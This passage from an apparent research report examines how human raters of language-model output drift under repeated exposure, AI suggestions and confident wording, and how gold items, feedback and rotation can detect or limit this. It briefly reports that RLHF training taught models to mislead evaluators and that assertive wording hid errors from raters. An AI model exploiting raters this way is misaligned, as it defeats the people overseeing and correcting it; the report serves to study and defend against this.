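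The third experiment is harder to interpret. The warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI, and warned and unwarned users alike erred far more than people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning helped afterwards, because unwarned users still differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while warned users no longer did. But warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly from each other. The warned users' 15% error rate was also more than double the 6% of people who worked alone, and that difference lost significance only after a correction for multiple comparisons.

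The experiments together are more persuasive than the third one alone. In a simple pooling of the three comparisons between warned and unwarned users (calculated here from the rounded figures), warned users made about 12 percentage points fewer errors after the AI phase, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 17. A warning therefore probably reduces bias inheritance in this task, though warned users still make more errors than people who worked alone.

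The warning seems to have mostly affected whether people took the AI's advice. It made no reliable difference to how they classified the evenly split samples in the first two experiments, and in the third, AI users as a whole leaned further towards the AI's error on these samples than people who worked alone. If classifying these samples the AI's way is a sign that people have learned its rule, the warning did little to prevent this. Warnings may do even less against the effects of repetition, given their weak results in Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis.

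People can also know how often an AI fails without using that knowledge. Of the three groups of students, the one that had read no figure for the AI's error rate estimated it most accurately, at 22%, but made the most errors. Professional raters already know that models make mistakes, since finding them is often their job. The second experiment lasted about 14 minutes on average, and a line of text that changes behaviour for that long might have little effect on someone who has read it every day for months.

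A warning can also do harm if it makes people reject good answers. That did not happen here, but the other samples were so easy that nearly everyone classified them correctly with or without help. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model.

### Judgement that shifts a little at a time

Of all the experiments on people working with AI, those in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) come closest to measuring drift. People answered before they saw the AI's answer, and the researchers tracked those first answers over hundreds of trials. In the tissue experiments, by contrast, people could see the AI's label while they decided.

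In Glickman and Sharot's main task, participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but fifty people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of a new set that was also evenly divided. The program amplified the bias because leaning towards the more common answer improves predictions when the training answers are noisy.

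Another 50 people did the task alone for 150 trials and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer to the same faces and could then change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first 50 of these trials and 61.4% in the last 50. They can't have been copying, because they hadn't yet seen the program's answer to those faces.

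Three more groups of 50 saw either the program's answers or other people's, with labels that were sometimes untrue.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose they were said to be | Changed own answer after a disagreement | Initial "more sad" answers, first to last 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's | An AI's | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| The program's | A person's | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Other people's | An AI's | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
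| Other people's | A person's | 11% | No reliable change |

The label had a large effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement, a form of advice-taking. Their initial answers drifted furthest when the answers they saw came from the program and were labelled as AI. This was partly because the program was more biased than the people it replaced, who answered "more sad" only about 55% of the time. Its bias was also more consistent, which made it easier to pick up.

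In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and then saw an algorithm's estimates, which were about 25 points too high on average. The 50 people who worked only with this algorithm developed an upward bias of about 5 points in their own estimates, and the bias grew by roughly a point with each block of trials. A separate group of 120 people worked with several algorithms in turn, and an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. This group believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same.

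These results fit rule learning better than repetition, since people saw new faces and new dots each time. They seem to have learned a different threshold for answering "more sad", or a habit of adding a few points to every estimate. Glickman and Sharot point out that this can be rational if people think the AI is better at the task than they are. They did not test how long the bias lasts.

Their last experiment tested whether merely seeing AI output changes people's judgement. One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. Between two rounds of choices, some looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, and the others looked at abstract patterns. White men's share of the choices rose from 32% to 38% among people who saw the generated pictures, and went from 28% to 27%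 among the rest. Participants only looked at the pictures, much as a rater who is scoring a response's tone only reads the claims in it. But the pictures showed different faces, so participants saw a repeated pattern rather than a repeated claim. Some may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment, because they knew that an AI had made the pictures of "financial managers" and were then asked to pick out a financial manager themselves.

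The closest equivalent in rating work is a project in which raters record a verdict and then see an automatic grader's. The experiments suggest that if the grader is systematically lenient, raters would become more lenient too, including on answers for which they hadn't yet seen the grader's verdict. An accurate grader might improve their judgement.

### Suggested labels and paid annotators

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested paid annotators, so its results are direct evidence about people who check a model's output. The 410 annotators produced over 7,000 annotations. Most of them read quotes from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", applied. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, usually a 2023 version of GPT-4, and could accept or ignore them.

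Five people annotated each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see its suggestions and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. One label, for people who said they based their health decisions on data, went from four quotes to 19. Someone using these labels to study the community would have reached a different conclusion about what mattered to it.

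The suggestions also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of annotators who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A company that uses labels made with a model's suggestions as its gold standard will therefore overrate that model.

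Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. One group saw the heading "Suggested tags" and another saw "Suggested tags from AI". Uptake was between 81% and 87% in both groups, and they found the suggestions about equally helpful. This is compatible with the effect of labels in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, because they compared answers attributed to an AI with answers attributed to a person. The annotators who saw the plain heading were not told the source and may well have assumed a computer was involved.

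Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster. They averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote when the suggestions came from GPT-4, compared with 54 for those without suggestions, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on check questions with fairly clear answers. The share of suggested labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. A manager could easily mistake this for better quality, since agreement between annotators usually suggests reliable work.

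Advice-taking is enough to explain these results. Annotators could see the suggestion when they decided, and they typically saw only 20 quotes, once each. Some may also have learned from the suggestions how the model applied a label, but Schroeder and colleagues did not have them continue without suggestions, so it is unknown whether any effect lasted. The labels are also matters of interpretation, so the model was not necessarily wrong where it differed from unaided annotators, and a shift towards its labels did not necessarily reduce accuracy. With factual claims, it is easier to establish that such a shift is an error, but raters can also check the claims, which might make them less dependent on suggestions.

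### Confident wording

Raters can also accept a false claim the first time they see it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. Paid crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, with instructions to check factual claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked some of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

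| Style of answer | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is a rough estimate of the share of errors the crowdworkers caught, assuming the errors they marked were real and the answers the researchers checked were typical. By this estimate, they missed fewer than half of the errors in cautious answers and about nine in ten in assertive ones. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims, so crowdworkers had less to check.

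This is direct evidence about raters of language-model output, and persuasive style best explains the result. The experiment compared styles of answer but did not vary how often anyone saw a claim. The models date from 2023 and made far more factual errors than current ones, so the rates are out of date, but people's response to a confident tone may have changed less.

Assertive wording could still make repetition more harmful. If raters remember their first verdicts, as truth-tagging implies, a rater who accepts an assertively worded error the first time would keep accepting it. More cautious wording might have led the rater to look the claim up, judge it false and remember that verdict.

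The crowdworkers' scores for overall quality show a similar pattern. More assertive answers received higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), although better answers may simply sound more assertive. People who had to look for specific errors before giving an overall score weighted those errors more heavily than people who gave only an overall score. This suggests that the questions on a rating form can change how much weight raters give to accuracy, and it provides some support from real rating work for the laboratory findings on accuracy-first judgement.

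### An experiment that would isolate repetition

None of these experiments varied only how often people saw the same false claim. The closest experiment that did, by Dash and colleagues, showed disinformation posts to members of the public. A direct test in rating work is feasible.

A company recruits working annotators and collects 60 false claims that models actually repeat, along with 60 true claims from the same models. A separate group rates all 120 for plausibility so that the company can match the true and false sets. For each rater, a computer randomly assigns the claims to appear 0, 1, 3, 9 or 27 times over four weeks, with 12 false and 12 true claims at each level. That makes 960 exposures per rater, or 48 a day over 20 working days, which fits easily into a queue of 200 answers. Because the assignment differs between raters, differences between the claims themselves cancel out.

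The claims should appear in ordinary answers to different questions, worded differently each time. Dash and colleagues designed their study expecting word-for-word copies, but not paraphrases, to make readers suspect manipulation. A rater who sees an identical sentence 27 times would probably also become suspicious.

At the end of the four weeks, each rater judges every claim once, in a new answer with no suggested verdict. The tone is the same for repeated and new claims. For each of the 60 false claims, the raters also judge a related false claim that they have never seen. For example, if the repeated claim is that one species of owl hunts only by day, the related claim might be that a similar species does. With this design, the possible causes would lead to different results.

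| Cause | False claims that appeared 27 times, compared with new ones | Unseen claims related to the repeated ones, compared with other unseen claims |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Raters accept more of them | Little or no rise |
| Rule learning | Raters accept more of them | A rise of similar size |
| Advice-taking | No difference, because a model makes both claims and no verdict accompanies either | No difference |
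| Persuasive style | No difference, because the tone is the same | No difference |

Mikell and Powell found that merely reading a claim can shift belief in what it implies, so in practice it would be harder to separate the effects of repetition from those of rule learning. Including some isolated facts, such as the year of a battle, would help because raters can't extend them to other cases.

Raters might also infer that a claim is true from how often the model makes it, even if the claim doesn't feel familiar. To measure this, the experiment could use Mattavelli and colleagues' method and add a note to a few new claims saying that the model often gives this answer. If the note raises acceptance as much as 27 real exposures do, familiarity contributes little.

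As a further check, the company could ask raters to judge claims on qualities other than truth. In their simulation, Bouleimen and colleagues also collected ratings of importance, sentiment and interest, and one language model rated repeated statements higher on every scale, which they classed as mere exposure. If human raters also found repeated claims clearer, more interesting and more important, they would be showing a general liking for familiar material, which might or might not include a change in their beliefs about the facts.

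Half of the raters should score only the tone of the answers during the four weeks, while the other half judge whether each claim is true. This would extend the kind of comparison made in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* from a single exposure to many. Raters should be free to look things up, as they are in real projects, and the software should record when they do, to show whether they check familiar claims less often.

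The number of raters depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual level of significance,

number of raters ≈ (2.8 × s ÷ d)²,

where d is the average rise in the false acceptance rate and s is how much that rise varies from one rater to another. Suppose raters accept 20% of new false claims and 25% of those they have seen 27 times, so that d is 5 percentage points. With only 12 claims at each level, chance alone makes the individual results vary a good deal, and allowing for some real differences between raters gives an s of about 20 points. The formula then calls for about 125 raters. Comparing the size of the effect between the tone group and the accuracy group takes about four times as many, or 500 in all, if the effect is 5 points in one group and absent in the other. A rise of only 2 points would need about six times as many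 raters again.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they ignore that repetition affects some claims more than others. The cost is still modest for a company that already employs hundreds of annotators, since the raters would do ordinary work for most of the four weeks.

The ethical problem is that the experiment may leave raters believing false things, so they need a full list of corrections at the end and a follow-up to check that they still accept them. The company should leave out claims that could hurt someone, such as advice about drugs in pregnancy, and keep the raters' verdicts on the planted claims out of any training data. A retest a month later would show whether an effect lasts, but some raters would have to wait until then for their corrections.

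## How drift changes labels and how gold-standard items detect it

A small shift in each rater's judgement can have a proportionally larger effect on a project's final labels. The best guide to the size of this shift is Lin and colleagues' study of content moderators, who accepted 45.3% of new headlines and 48.5% of repeated ones. Applying these figures to raters of model output is an inference.

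### From one rater's verdict to a majority vote

If the plausibility of claims follows a bell curve, the moderators' rise corresponds to a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations. The same shift would raise a false acceptance rate from 20% to about 22.3%.

Many projects have several raters judge each claim and keep the majority verdict. If five raters judge independently and each accepts a false claim with probability p, the majority accepts it with probability

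10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Voting gives the wrong label to 5.8% of false claims when each rater misjudges 20% of them, and to 7.7% when each misjudges 22.3%. Voting still removes most of the errors, but the number that remain rises by a third, while each rater's own errors rise by only about 12%. In a project with 10,000 false claims, about 190 more would be labelled "true".

The calculation assumes that all five raters have seen the claim before and that repetition affects them as much as it affected the moderators, who had seen each headline once, a few minutes earlier. If many exposures doubled the shift, as Hassan and Barber's results suggest they might, each rater would accept 24.8% of false claims and the majority vote would accept about 10%. If the raters had judged whether the claim was true when they first saw it, there might be no shift.

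The assumption that raters err independently is the most doubtful, because some false claims fool nearly everyone. Suppose nine in ten false claims each fool 15% of raters and the tenth fools 65%. The average is still 20%, but the majority accepts 10.0% of false claims before the shift and 11.4% after it. Voting therefore works less well than it would with independent errors, even before the shift, and drift raises its error rate by a smaller proportion.

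### From labels to the reward model

When raters compare answers, developers usually analyse their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r_A and r_B are scores for the quality of the two answers, which the reward model tries to learn. Suppose answer A contains a recurring error, and familiarity makes it seem better to every rater by an amount b. The chance becomes

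P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + b).

Averaging over more raters preserves the familiarity bias b, because the observed share of choices gets closer to the probability that includes b. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly will overrate answer A by b. The bias cancels only if answer B is equally familiar, because b then applies to both answers.

The moderators' rise corresponds to a b of about 0.13. If unbiased raters would choose the false answer 20% of the time, a bias of this size raises the figure to 22%, and the model still learns to avoid the error. But if they would choose it 48% of the time, the bias raises the figure to 51%, and training reinforces the error. A shared familiarity bias therefore does the most harm when raters can barely tell which answer is better.

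Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material. They suggest that it may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In their model, if a fraction f of the labels comes from affected raters, and strain changes those raters' chance of preferring an answer by δ, the average chance across all labels changes by f × δ. If strain affects a fifth of the labels and shifts them by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model then learns a difference of about 0.12 between two answers it should score equally.

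Training can enlarge that difference. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(Δr ÷ λ), where Δr is the error in the reward difference and λ sets how strongly developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. With λ at 0.1, an error of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. Real training may stop well before reaching this ideal.

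They also show why a large workforce can make a biased result look precise. For example, 1,000 raters in five teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' judgements, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less certain but does not change the shared shift. All these values are illustrative, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but report no data from raters.

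Training a model on human approval can also make its errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that evaluators approved more of a model's incorrect answers after such training, even though no evaluator saw the same question twice.

### Why routine checks can miss a shared shift

Developers commonly test a reward model on human labels held out from its training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test can miss bias in the raters' judgement. If the same raters produced both the training labels and the held-out labels, a model that has learned their bias will predict the held-out labels well.

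A reward model's accuracy can also be a poor measure of the damage done by wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers was more sensitive. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Swapping the closest comparisons did far more damage than swapping the clearest, which is worrying because familiarity would mostly change close decisions. But Wu's swaps went in both directions, whereas familiarity would favour particular errors. Even the larger model also had only 2 billion parameters.

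Asking raters whether their standards have changed may not help much either. Wu also had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and justify their choices. In four comparisons per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. The result is direct evidence about people who rate model output, but it comes from swapped answers rather than repeated exposure, and some participants may have noticed a swap without reporting it.

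A company can give raters the same item in two sessions, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend to find answers that don't reflect a stable opinion. This only measures consistency, so it doesn't detect a rater who accepts the tetracycline error every time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using work records to check whether changes in labels correlate with what raters have recently read, how long they have worked, or the date of a new model version or set of instructions. To study repetition, a company could count how often each rater has read a claim and see whether acceptance rises with the count. If it still does after allowing for topic, model version and instructions, repetition might be the cause. But a rater might also accept a claim more often after looking it up and finding it correct, so the company needs to know which claims are true.

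### Comparing new and familiar gold-standard items

A gold-standard item is one whose correct label someone has already established from reliable sources. To detect the effect of repetition, a company needs four kinds of item for each rater: true and false claims the rater has never seen, and true and false claims the rater has already seen in ordinary work. The items should appear at regular intervals throughout the project, in ordinary-looking answers.

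The invented figures below show how three causes of drift would affect a rater who starts by accepting 20% of false claims and 80% of true ones. The gold set contains equal numbers of true and false claims.

| Cause | New false claims accepted | Familiar false claims accepted | New true claims accepted | Familiar true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
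| Repetition | 20% | 25% | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| General leniency | 25% | 25% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| Fatigue | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A manager who sees only the last column can't distinguish repetition or leniency from no drift. If only the model's errors recur, and no true claims become familiar, repetition lowers overall accuracy to about 79%, but slight fatigue could do the same. The manager can tell these two apart from the separate acceptance rates, because only repetition makes raters accept familiar claims more often than new ones. The difference may be less clear in practice, since a tired rater might also rely more on familiarity.

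The company should compare familiar and new claims in the same week, because raters also improve with practice. For example, practice might cut a rater's acceptance of new false claims from 20% to 15%, while repetition keeps acceptance of familiar ones at 20%. Comparing only the familiar claims at the start and end of the project would show no change and miss the 5-point gap between familiar and new claims.

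The company should also assign answers to raters at random. Otherwise a gap might appear only because a model's recurring errors are more plausible than its rare ones.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) shows both the value of an unchanged item and the problem with using only one. Zhang and colleagues asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, and participants did not know it would return. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to adjust the system that selected the AI ideas. The second selection seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once they accounted for the change in ratings of the unchanged idea.

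That idea's average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the researchers may not have become more lenient on average. There is stronger evidence that individuals scored inconsistently. One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the change was more than noise.

The design also can't show why the average rose. The researchers had seen the unchanged idea before, so familiarity could have raised its score without any change in their general standards. In that case, subtracting the rise from the scores of new AI ideas would correct for a bias that never affected those scores. A second human-written idea, equally good but new in the second round, would have helped separate familiarity from a change in standards.

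### How many judgements the check needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a company needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

independent judgements in each group. Distinguishing 20% from 22.3% takes about 4,950 judgements of new false claims and as many of familiar ones. Distinguishing 20% from 25% takes about 1,100 of each.

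If one in 20 answers contains a gold-standard item, a rater who sees 200 answers a day will judge 200 of these items in 20 working days, 50 of each of the four kinds. At that rate, one rater would need more than eight years to supply 4,950 judgements of familiar false claims, but 50 raters would need only two months. For the 5-point difference, 22 raters could supply enough judgements in a month. The check can therefore detect drift in a team, but rarely in a single rater.

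Common practice is to use far fewer gold items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who gives 4,000 answers a month would therefore get 63 gold questions. Even if all 63 were false claims, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The rule may be adequate for identifying careless workers, but it provides too few questions to detect a shift of 2 points.

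Judgements by the same rater or about the same claim aren't fully independent, so a company may need more judgements. The design above limits this problem by having each rater judge equal numbers of new and familiar claims. A generally lenient rater then raises both rates, and most of that leniency cancels in the comparison. Testing whether the gap has grown since an earlier month takes about twice as many judgements in each group, because the earlier gap is uncertain too.

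The check needs fewer judgements if raters score each claim from "definitely false" to "definitely true" instead of answering yes or no. A yes-or-no verdict discards the difference between a rater who is sure a claim is false and one who nearly accepted it. If the scores follow a bell curve and repetition shifts them by 0.08 standard deviations, about 2,450 judgements per group are enough to detect the shift.

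### Drift in exam and clinical scoring

Exam boards have long checked whether essay markers' standards change, sometimes by having markers rescore old answers and comparing the new scores with the original ones. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of answers to rescore can make standards appear to drift. In an extreme case based on their example, the markers' standards stay the same, but scoring is so unreliable that any answer has an even chance of getting 1 or 2. If the board rescores 90 answers that first got 2 and ten that first got 1, the average falls from 1.9 to about 1.5, and the markers seem stricter. If it rescores 20 answers that first got 2 and 80 that first got 1, the average rises from 1.2 to about 1.5, and they seem more lenient.

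A company could make this mistake by building its gold set from false claims that a rater correctly rejected in the first month. If the rater accepts 20% of false claims more or less at random, acceptance of this set will go from zero to 20% without any drift. Donoghue and Sgammato correct for this by taking answers with the same first score and comparing second scores given at the time with second scores given later. In their simulations, this method detected drift well, while the usual comparison gave misleading results. A company can avoid the problem more simply by choosing gold items without looking at how its raters judged them.

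Evidence on how much exam markers drift is mixed. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed essay markers through five periods and found that their severity drifted towards the average. Checking only the team's average could easily miss this change. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports little change in mathematics marking, slightly stricter marking of short English answers, and changes in both directions for essays. The total effect on students' results was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

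This is some reason not to expect large drift whenever people score for a long time, although the summary comes from a company that sells scoring. The markers' changes also went in both directions, so they could partly cancel in a student's total, whereas a shared shift towards a model's recurring errors would not.

Clinical researchers have found that initial training doesn't guarantee steady judgement later. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush teeth, observers had to match earlier expert coding closely before they could analyse the videos. A second observer later coded ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the first results, which exposed drift in the person who had coded brushing movements. Double coding can catch one coder's drift in this way, but not drift that both coders share.

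An outside standard can reveal drift that raters share. *Developing a novel tool to assess the ability to self-administer medication* describes two raters who scored videos of patients in blocks of 20. Two other researchers agreed on a reference score for one patient in each block, and the raters also scored one patient's video three times over four weeks without seeing their earlier scores. Together, these checks test accuracy and consistency, but one reference case per block is far too few to measure a small shift. Such checks may be uncommon. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* cites an analysis of 63 published papers, few of which examined or described how reliable the ratings were during the study.

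### How gold sets fail

A gold-standard item becomes more familiar to a rater each time they see it. If a rater sees a false claim in March and again in April, and the company still counts it as new, the comparison with familiar claims is no longer valid. If each rater sees 100 new items a month, a pool of 300 lasts three months. The company can still use an old item with raters who haven't seen it.

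Raters may also recognise gold-standard items as tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that small pools of these items cause problems when questions repeat and workers flag them. Raters who know which items are tests can take more care with those and less with the rest, so their scores on gold items may stay the same while their ordinary labels get worse.

*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) shows how much a flawed gold set can distort ratings. The researchers found systematic behaviour among a group of suspicious workers, and recommended that a file's metadata not correspond to the expected answer. With the original gold questions, viewers' ratings suggested that moderate compression clearly damaged the video. With replacement questions, the ratings suggested almost no visible damage, as theory predicted. The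 researchers also checked the first set of gold questions by hiding a second set in each session. People who passed the first set answered 97.5% of the hidden questions correctly.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold questions that have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In experiments with paid annotators comparing model answers, such questions revealed more about people's behaviour than standard attention checks. To detect drift, the questions also shouldn't be too easy. If raters accept only 1% of the false claims in a gold set, a shift like the moderators' would raise that to about 1.2%, and detecting the difference would take around 30,000 judgements per group.

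Liu and colleagues also treat poor work mainly as a lack of effort, which a bonus can correct, but a rater misled by familiarity may be working hard. They use a reward model to select their golden questions, which would be risky here. A reward model trained on labels from drifting raters could give its highest confidence to some of the comparisons those raters got wrong.

Labels can carry a model's errors if annotators saw its suggestions while labelling. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes two annotators who first corrected a language model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 pieces of text. They then tried labelling without seeing the model's labels, but the researchers returned to the first procedure for another 160 pieces. High agreement under that procedure doesn't show that the model was right. Schroeder and colleagues found that labels made with a model's suggestions greatly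 inflated its measured performance. Even experts who work without suggestions should label gold items from sources instead of memory, because they may have read the same recurring errors as everyone else.

A gold set with perfect labels can still fail to detect drift if it leaves out the errors that the model repeats. Raters could go on rejecting false claims about geography at the usual rate while slowly coming to accept the model's wrong advice on tetracycline. The company therefore needs to look for recurring errors in each new version of the model, for example by asking it the same questions many times and having a person check the consistent answers against sources.

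### Telling raters when they were wrong

Gold-standard items can also help correct drift, because the company knows the right answer and can tell the rater. Ye and colleagues compared several ways of telling people, either when they first saw a statement or soon afterwards, that it was false.

| Signal that the statement was false | g | 95% confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
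| Feedback at the end of the first phase | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |
| Feedback immediately after the statement | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
| Bare label, such as "disputed" | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |

These figures are probably changes from the usual repetition effect, which means that labels made little difference. If they were instead the size of the effect under each signal, a bare label would have almost removed it, but Ye and colleagues write that labels had no reliable effect. The figures also average about −0.7, close to the reported difference of −0.66 between false signals in general and no signal. On either reading, people who received feedback judged repeated falsehoods to be less true than new ones.

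Ye and colleagues urge caution because several of the categories contain few effects. The advantage of delayed over immediate feedback could easily be due to chance, because the immediate group has only two effects. Also, the participants were not raters. Still, feedback has the most promising numbers of any signal in the table, and it fits rating work well. At the end of a day, a company could show raters the false claims they had accepted, along with the correct facts and a source. The feedback should also include some true claims they had wrongly rejected, so that they don't just learn to reject more.

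Once raters have received feedback on an item, it is no longer a reliable measure of their judgement, because a rater who later rejects the claim may only be remembering the correction. A company can solve this by teaching raters with one set of items and measuring them with a separate hidden set, as in the video study. The hidden set should contain recurring errors that the feedback hasn't covered. Otherwise the company will only learn whether raters remember the corrections, not whether they can resist the model's other mistakes.

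## Rotation, blinding and other changes to the rating work

Gold-standard items and feedback help a company find and correct drift. The company can also change the work so that less drift occurs, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives some reason to try. Evaluators in that study judged answers from several language models over three rounds and came to tolerate speculative content as "good enough". This is direct evidence of drift in people who rate model output, but it doesn't show that repetition caused it. The evaluators also had a great deal to verify, which probably made the drift worse.

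### Rotation

Rotation limits how often each rater meets the same claim. If the effect of repetition grows with the logarithm of n + 1, where n is the number of earlier exposures, cutting a rater's exposures from 27 to nine lowers it by

1 − ln(10) ÷ ln(28) ≈ 0.31,

or 31%. The averages that Hassan and Barber measured suggest a saving of only about 7%, since one exposure already produced half of the rise and ratings hardly changed after nine. A company that moves raters after a month has therefore waited too long.

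The benefit also depends on how many raters share the work. Suppose a model makes the same error 27 times during a project. The table shows the average effect of familiarity across the 27 judgements, as a percentage of the average when one rater makes them all. One column uses the logarithmic curve, and the other uses straight lines between Hassan and Barber's measured averages.

| Raters | Exposures each | Judgements by someone new to the error | Average effect, logarithmic curve | Average effect, measured averages |
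|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 of 27 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 9 | 3 of 27 | 59% | 75% |
| 9 | 3 | 9 of 27 | 25% | 43% |
| 27 | 1 | 27 of 27 | 0% | 0% |

Using three raters instead of one would remove only a quarter of the effect if the measured averages are right. These figures are rough because they come from trivia experiments, not rating work.

When several raters vote on each claim, adding a few newcomers may work better than rotating everyone a little. Suppose a newcomer accepts 20% of false claims, a slightly familiar rater 22.3% and a very familiar one 24.8%, as in the earlier voting example. By majority vote, a panel of five slightly familiar raters accepts 7.7% of false claims, while a panel of one very familiar rater and four newcomers accepts 6.5%.

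A company can replace the people on a project, move them to other topics or give them a different model's answers. New people have never seen the model's errors, but they need training and don't yet know how it tends to answer. A change of topic replaces nearly all the claims a rater reads. It also takes specialists out of their field, where they are more likely to know the relevant facts, and judging truth early seems to protect people longest when they have that knowledge. Switching models keeps specialists in their field, but models share some of their errors, and a rater who meets the tetracycline error again from a second model may take it as confirmation. Generalists can probably change topics with little downside. Switching models makes more sense for specialists, provided someone has checked that the models make different errors.

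No known study has tested rotation among content moderators or people who rate model output. The best evidence comes from inspectors. *A Tale of Repetition* analyses restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning ones, partly because restaurants adapted to what their usual inspector cared about. After allowing for differences between inspectors, the study found that a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous one had on a second visit, probably because the new one paid closer attention.

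Both explanations could apply to rating. A rater may read the hundredth answer about antibiotics less carefully than the first. And because developers train models on raters' choices, a model could adapt to its regular raters, much as the restaurants did, by making the kinds of error those raters miss.

Factory inspections show a similar pattern. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), the risk that a US medical device plant would later recall a product rose by 21% after the same government investigator's second inspection, and by 57% after the third. Recalls are a more objective measure than violations, because a returning inspector may report fewer violations at a plant that has improved. But in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Enno Siemsen, who co-wrote the research, suggests that managers and investigators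 grow familiar with each other and the plant relaxes its standards, which has no close parallel in rating. Neither study measured whether inspectors came to believe anything false, so they support rotation more as a way to renew attention than as a way to prevent the illusory truth effect.

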